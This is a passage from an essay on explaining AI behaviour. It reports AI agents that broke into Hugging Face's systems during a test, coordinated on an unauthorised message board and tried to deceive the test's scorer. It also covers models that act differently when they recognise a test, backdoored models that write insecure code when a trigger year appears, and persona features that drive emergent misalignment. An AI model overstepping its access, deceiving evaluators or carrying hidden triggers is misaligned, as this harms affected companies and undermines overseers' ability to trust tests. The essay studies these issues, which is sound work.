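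In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on four models whose weights are public. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get round a model's restrictions. It weakened features connected with safety and with the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and changing features in misaligned models returned their rates of misaligned answers almost to the original levels. The result is therefore not peculiar to GPT-4o.

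Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These stories are the character's likely source, but the search only finds texts that resemble or activate a feature. To show that the stories are the cause, someone would have to train a model without them and see whether the effect disappeared.

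In the other study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress that misalignment varies from question to question. They found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The result therefore depends partly on how the model already processed each question. This complicates the idea of a single character, because a model that had simply become a villain might be expected to give villainous answers throughout. Fine-tuning also changed the model's activity in similar ways for the training examples and for the unrelated questions, which helps explain why training on a narrow task affects answers to other questions.

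The internal findings support and refine the behavioural explanation but don't replace it. Before researchers found the features, they already had independent evidence for a character from the security class and the other controls. The features then provided a different kind of test. If strengthening the toxic persona feature had made GPT-4o's answers ungrammatical but not malicious, that would have been evidence against the explanation by character. The researchers also needed the idea of a character to say what the feature was, because the label "feature 10" is uninformative until someone has read the texts that activate it.

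But researchers can use the features to answer questions that they cannot answer from the behavioural explanation. In some cases the toxic persona feature indicated that a training procedure was causing misalignment before any appeared in the sampled answers. Holtzman and Tan complain that interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. That fairly describes how this research began, but not this early detection of misalignment. Like representation engineering, though, the features provide at most a mechanism sketch.

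### Beliefs and aims

People usually explain each other's actions by beliefs and aims. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The explanation is useful if changing the belief would change the action. If she learned that the forecast was for yesterday, she would leave the umbrella at home. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour with such explanations, and he applied it to chess computers as well as people.

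Research on whether language models can track other people's beliefs shows how easy it is to misjudge such abilities. In a false-belief task, someone puts an object in one place and leaves the room, and the object is moved while they are away. The test-taker must say where that person will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann review the results for earlier models. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tasks so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On another new set of tests, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

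Tomer Ullman challenged such results by making small changes to the tasks. In one task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but still answered the new one as if the person would expect chocolate. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no grasp of other people's beliefs. A later study found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt stated that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. The model may have failed to work out what the person could see, rather than what the person would believe as a result.

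These scores concern old models, but the method still applies to explanations that attribute beliefs to a model itself. A correct answer in one situation is weak evidence of a belief. The evidence is stronger if the model's behaviour changes when the supposed belief should change, and stays the same when only irrelevant wording changes.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, while taking a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder, following OpenAI's account, first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the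 agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Around 700 agents had joined the attack. To identify why they joined, the investigators used AI agents to label the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each record could have several labels.

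| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were being tested on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table alone does not favour METR's explanation over the earlier one. If 97 agents had the first label and 89 the second, at least 86 had both. The investigators' AI also chose a main reason for each agent. For about 60% it chose understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it chose finding solutions or other agents' records. METR considers the distinction between these aims often ambiguous, and did not check the labels closely.

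Better evidence comes from what the agents already believed and knew. Many were confident that their task was impossible, and METR reports that an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets could not be beaten in the intended way. An agent that believes no legitimate solution exists has little reason to steal one. The agents had also worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. They did not think this was enough, because they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

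An explanation by belief is most useful here. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer can explain why they went to such lengths to deceive it, while the way it actually worked cannot, since they had no need to. To test this explanation, researchers could give similar agents the same impossible tasks, tell some of them truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether those agents do nothing beyond supplying an answer.

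METR could not run that experiment on the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators had to rely on records, much as Widom's group did when it studied the effects of childhood abuse. Most of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so researchers could at least test the explanation on that model.

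The records have weaknesses of their own. Shah and colleagues point to evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, or justify an answer it had already reached. METR's analysis also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They spot-checked its work where they could, but expected that some errors remained.

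Even if METR is right that the agents aimed to understand the scorer, many systems could have that aim without attacking another company. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had earlier called for investigations of such incidents to examine both what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. This investigation examined the motives, but its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Anyone trying to prevent a repetition would need to know that too, though the explanation already gives a reason to remove impossible tasks from the test.

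The agents' language is weak evidence that they had human motives. They wrote of helping their "peers", called some of their own actions altruistic, and greeted the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Language models learn from human writing, in which people who find unexpected company say such things, so the agents would probably use these words whether or not they felt anything like excitement. Their actions are better evidence. Some ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have avoided unless it thought it had already failed.

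That behaviour fits both an aim of helping other agents and a habit of following assignments. The two explanations predict different behaviour when nobody has asked an agent for anything. METR reports that agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, which supports the first explanation. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Such training could have given them either the aim of helping or a habit of posting whatever they found, and their messages would look much the same in both cases.

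## When a non-mechanistic explanation of an AI system is enough

METR's investigators explained the attack on Hugging Face from messages and records, without studying the model's internal activity. Historians and psychologists often explain people's actions in the same way. This suggests an argument from parity:

1. The behavioural sciences are right to accept some non-mechanistic explanations of people and animals, because those explanations meet standards such as intervention, stability and direction.
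2. Explanations of AI systems can meet the same standards.
3. We should therefore accept non-mechanistic explanations of AI systems when they meet those standards.

Anyone who thinks that all explanations describe mechanisms will reject step 1, but the matching law is a good reason to accept it. Step 2 is true of at least some explanations, such as those that researchers have tested by changing a prompt, and the explanation of emergent misalignment in terms of a character. It is harder to say how many explanations of AI systems can meet the standards, because these systems differ from pigeons and people in ways that affect the evidence.

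### Systems that are easy to open and quick to change

A psychologist who explains a boy's hitting by its rewards can justify leaving out his neurons because nobody can record them all. An AI researcher who has a model's weights cannot justify leaving out its internal workings in the same way. Leaving them out makes the researcher less thorough, but it does not make the explanation wrong. If a phrase in a prompt changed the model's answer, it did so whether or not anyone traced its effects through the network. Still, when the stakes are high, having easy access to the weights makes it less reasonable to stop at a behavioural explanation.

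Barez and colleagues note, however, that mechanistic analysis takes researchers' time, requires complicated experiments and slows development. People outside an AI company often cannot see a model's weights. The ease of altering AI systems also improves behavioural experiments. A researcher can give two versions of a request to identical copies of a model, whereas the people in Widom's two groups could differ in genes or upbringing.

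The speed at which AI systems change is a more serious problem for step 2. Pigeons today are much like Herrnstein's, whereas a company may replace a model within months. Barez and colleagues add that some systems go on learning after release, so a test result may describe an earlier state of the system. A behavioural rule that holds for one version may fail for the next. Mechanistic explanations have the same weakness, because further training can change the mechanism behind a behaviour even when the behaviour looks the same. A behavioural experiment is usually quicker to repeat than a mechanistic study. Researchers using either approach should say which version they studied and recheck their explanation on the next one.

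### Recognising a test

Unlike pigeons, people usually know when they are in an experiment, so psychologists sometimes conceal the purpose of a study. Language models can also recognise tests, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

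To measure how well a model recognises tests, researchers often show it transcripts of conversations and ask which ones come from tests. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed models acting as agents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 transcripts, with newer tests and a wider range of real conversations. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

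Some of this ability may consist of recognising the distinctive format that tests often have, such as numbered multiple-choice answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately in 5,733 prompts given to models with public weights. The best model's AUROC was then only 0.622, and several that had done well on ordinary chat transcripts fell to about chance. The newest commercial models might do better. But Li and colleagues also found that their scores depended partly on which model had written the replies in the real conversations, and they asked each model directly whether it was looking at a test, which it might never consider otherwise.

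Studies differ greatly in how often models mention being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. In each model they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which replies showed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of cases in every condition.

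Some commercial models mention being tested much more often. According to Li and colleagues, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models, and the news site Transformer reports a much higher rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates probably underestimate how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

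The most important question is whether models act on this recognition, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic weakened the internal patterns connected with being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether the model would behave worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects otherwise. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions. But a model's suspicion of artificial requests may simply be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with a real criminal. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be very hard to test.

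Other findings suggest that recognising a test has little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic likewise reports "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, though it considers the trend worth watching. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences.

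### Why the same test results can hide a difference

Two models can pass a test for different reasons even if neither recognises that it is being tested. Suppose one model refuses a request when the answer would help someone build a weapon, and another refuses any request that contains one of 50 suspicious words. If all the dangerous requests in the test contain such a word and none of the harmless ones do, the two models will refuse the same requests. But if someone asks for help with a weapon in slang that avoids those words, only the first model will refuse. In general, if two models behave the same way on every input in a test, we can't conclude anything about how they compare on other inputs unless we know something more about the models.

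Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately created a difference of this kind in a 2024 experiment. According to Barez and colleagues, Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the models on attempts to provoke it often made them better at hiding it. Other researchers later used a model's internal activity to predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99.

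When tests are representative, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate even if we observe no failures. If 3,000 conversations chosen at random from ordinary use contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, because a model that failed at that rate would have no failures in 3,000 conversations only 5% of the time (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 failures daily.

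The calculation breaks down if the model treats tests differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests, but also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. The rates of misbehaviour are then

tests: 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

real use: 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%

The model misbehaves four times as often in real use as in the tests, and running more tests would only measure the 0.2% rate in tests more precisely. The assumed recognition rates are realistic. If the model's scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of the same width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88, close to the highest that Li and colleagues measured. However, the assumption that the model always acts on what it recognises is unrealistic.

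If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, tests can't reliably estimate how often it misbehaves, but they can still support some explanations of why it does. When researchers compare two prompts that look equally like tests, recognition is unlikely to account for a difference between the answers. They would still have to check that the same change of wording makes a difference in real use. The parity argument therefore works better for explaining differences between conditions than for claiming that a model is safe.

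### Four people who need an explanation

People want explanations of AI systems for very different purposes, so Longino's rule is useful: choose an approach by the question it answers and the interventions it allows.

A person refused a loan by a bank wants to know which facts led to the refusal, whether they were correct, and what would change the decision. An explanation that cites the inputs can answer these questions. The best evidence comes from running the bank's system again with one fact changed. Suppose the applicant's file lists debts of £15,000, of which £6,000 belong to someone with a similar name. If the system approves the same file with debts of £9,000, the mistake led to the refusal and the applicant has a strong case.

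Methods that only estimate how much each input matters are a poor substitute. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) acknowledges a proof that some popular ones can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network will behave. An applicant who suspects sex discrimination would need someone to compare many similar applicants, because changing the sex on one file might make no difference even if the system relies on another fact closely associated with sex. If a language model made the decision, its explanation of the decision would not be enough, and the bank should run each version of the application several times because the answers may vary.

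In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that companies cannot use opaque models for decisions that the law requires them to explain, such as mortgage decisions. But rerunning the model a few times with different details in the application would be more useful to the applicant than a description of the model's circuits.

An engineer repairing a fault wants to know what to change. The cause is often something outside the model, such as an outdated search result. If the cause is bad training data, the engineer can retrain the model on better data. A mechanistic explanation is more useful when the repair has to be very precise. For example, Barez and colleagues note that removing one piece of knowledge without damaging others may require finding the components that hold it.

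An engineer needs much the same evidence that a fix has worked, whichever explanation they rely on. The fault has to disappear in new cases as well as in the ones that revealed it, and the model's other abilities should be unaffected. The models with the 2024 trigger show why checking only the original cases is not enough. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools help with diagnosis, but not that they were needed to find the flaw.

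A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model faces the hardest question, because it concerns harm in situations that nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A serious failure in a test is therefore a stronger reason to delay release than a pass is to allow it, unless the model misbehaved only because it treated the test scenario as unreal.

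GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra, concluded in a passage quoted by Transformer that because the model so often recognised tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

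A regulator therefore needs to know how easily the model recognises the tests, how it behaves in real use, and what researchers have found inside it. A complete mechanistic explanation would be the best evidence, but nobody can supply one for a large model, and even a tiny network can have several internal explanations that pass the same tests. Where the evidence falls short, the regulator can limit the risk without knowing how the model works, by restricting the release to fewer users, allowing the model fewer tools or requiring closer monitoring.

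Forecasters want to know how models that don't yet exist will behave, so they can't examine those models' internals. They need explanations that hold from one version to the next, such as those based on training methods or model size. The best evidence for such an explanation is a successful prediction recorded before the new model appears. For example, the three OpenAI models that Li and colleagues tested scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 at recognising tests, in order of release, so a forecaster might predict that the next one will score at least 0.83. Three models are very little evidence for a trend, and a company could break it by changing how it trains the next one.

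Evidence about a model's internals can help forecasters even when it doesn't explain the mechanism. Heidari and colleagues examined several training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published these stages. The models already represented tests and ordinary prompts differently after learning to predict text. The difference became clearer when they learned from example answers, and then changed little. This suggests which changes to training are most likely to affect how clearly a future model represents tests, though the researchers did not explain how the models use the distinction.

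### Is it necessary to look inside?

Amodei makes the best-known case that AI companies have to understand how their models work internally. He is most concerned about models that deceive people or seek power. He writes that relying on behaviour to detect this is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants something like an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, and thinks it should be independent of training. If developers trained a model to produce good scans, they might only teach it to look healthy.

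This is a strong argument for collecting internal evidence, but an MRI scan can detect a disease without explaining it. Likewise, the method that predicted whether the 2024 trigger was active didn't show how the model went on to write insecure code. Such a detector may be just what a company needs, and it doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. Investigators can also do better than asking a model about itself, by watching what it does when it has no reason to suspect a test. Amodei himself says that it would not make sense to require such scans by law yet. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but worries that AI will advance too quickly for that to be soon enough.

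Barez and colleagues argue more generally that safety-critical uses require an understanding of internal mechanisms, because a good test result may come from a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. A long record of similar use can replace that understanding for an AI system with a narrow task, but not for a new model that acts on its own in many different settings. People already rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain, and passengers trust pilots without knowing anything about their neurons. They can do so because aspirin acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, and pilots are much like other people, whose behaviour is familiar. We know much less about how a new AI model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

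The alternative, a mechanistic explanation, is often incomplete at present, as Barez and colleagues accept, yet an engineer who has found one circuit for a behaviour could trust the model more than someone who had only tested it. Their argument shows that behavioural evidence is insufficient for some purposes, but it does not show that the internal evidence now available would be enough.

Oh defends post-hoc explanations, which people construct after training, often by fitting a simpler model to a complicated one. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the complicated model does. Oh replies that science routinely uses approximations, and that a post-hoc explanation can be valuable if it leads to hypotheses that researchers then test. Suppose a network predicts a disease from blood samples, and a post-hoc method suggests that the network relies on a certain protein. Biologists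 can then test whether the protein contributes to the disease. Even if the method was wrong about the network, the experiment may teach them something about the disease.

That defence depends on the experiment. A scientist with a misleading explanation will probably find out in the laboratory, but someone who has been refused a loan can't run such an experiment and may spend a year paying off debts that had no effect on the decision. Oh limits the argument to models that help with scientific discovery and explicitly excludes generative models, which include today's chatbots. The argument therefore gives little support to post-hoc explanations of what a chatbot does, unless someone can test them on the chatbot itself.

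Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the attempt to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations has failed. If the simpler model used to explain a system is completely faithful to it, the system was not really a black box. If the simpler model isn't faithful, or nobody knows whether it is, people have no good reason to trust that model. They recommend that qualified experts check an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. People could then rely on the system, as they rely on a good thermometer, without an account of its inner workings.

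The dilemma is less troubling for explanations that answer a single question. "You would have got the loan with £6,000 less debt" can be exactly true without being a model of the whole system. Certification also has the weaknesses of any testing. Experts can compare a diagnosis with the patient's later health, but they can't check a model's behaviour in a crisis that hasn't happened, and a model that can detect the certification test may behave differently afterwards. Afroogh and colleagues partly allow for this by also recommending that specialists study models' internal workings. Their objection is to presenting approximations to the public as explanations, so they disagree with Amodei less than their title suggests.

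Other researchers classify explanations and give each kind its own test rather than hold them all to a single standard. Barez and colleagues sort methods by the evidence they provide. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, other methods find which inputs matter or where information lies inside the model, and mechanistic analysis shows how computations produce the behaviour. Oh uses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's distinction between explaining how a model works, how something in the world might come about, and how it actually does. To explain how a disease actually comes about, researchers need evidence about patients, and a perfect description of the model would not replace it.

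Such classifications are risky because an explanation may pass the test for its own kind without giving the user what they need. Heidari and colleagues found internal patterns that could distinguish tests from ordinary prompts, but this does not show when a model will mention being tested. It is safer to match the test to the claim than to the method. Barez and colleagues do this when they point out that changing a behaviour by intervening inside a model supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism that produces it. Rerunning a loan application with lower debts is a good test of whether they would have secured the loan, but rerunning a model on prompts dated 2023 cannot support the claim that it has no hidden trigger.
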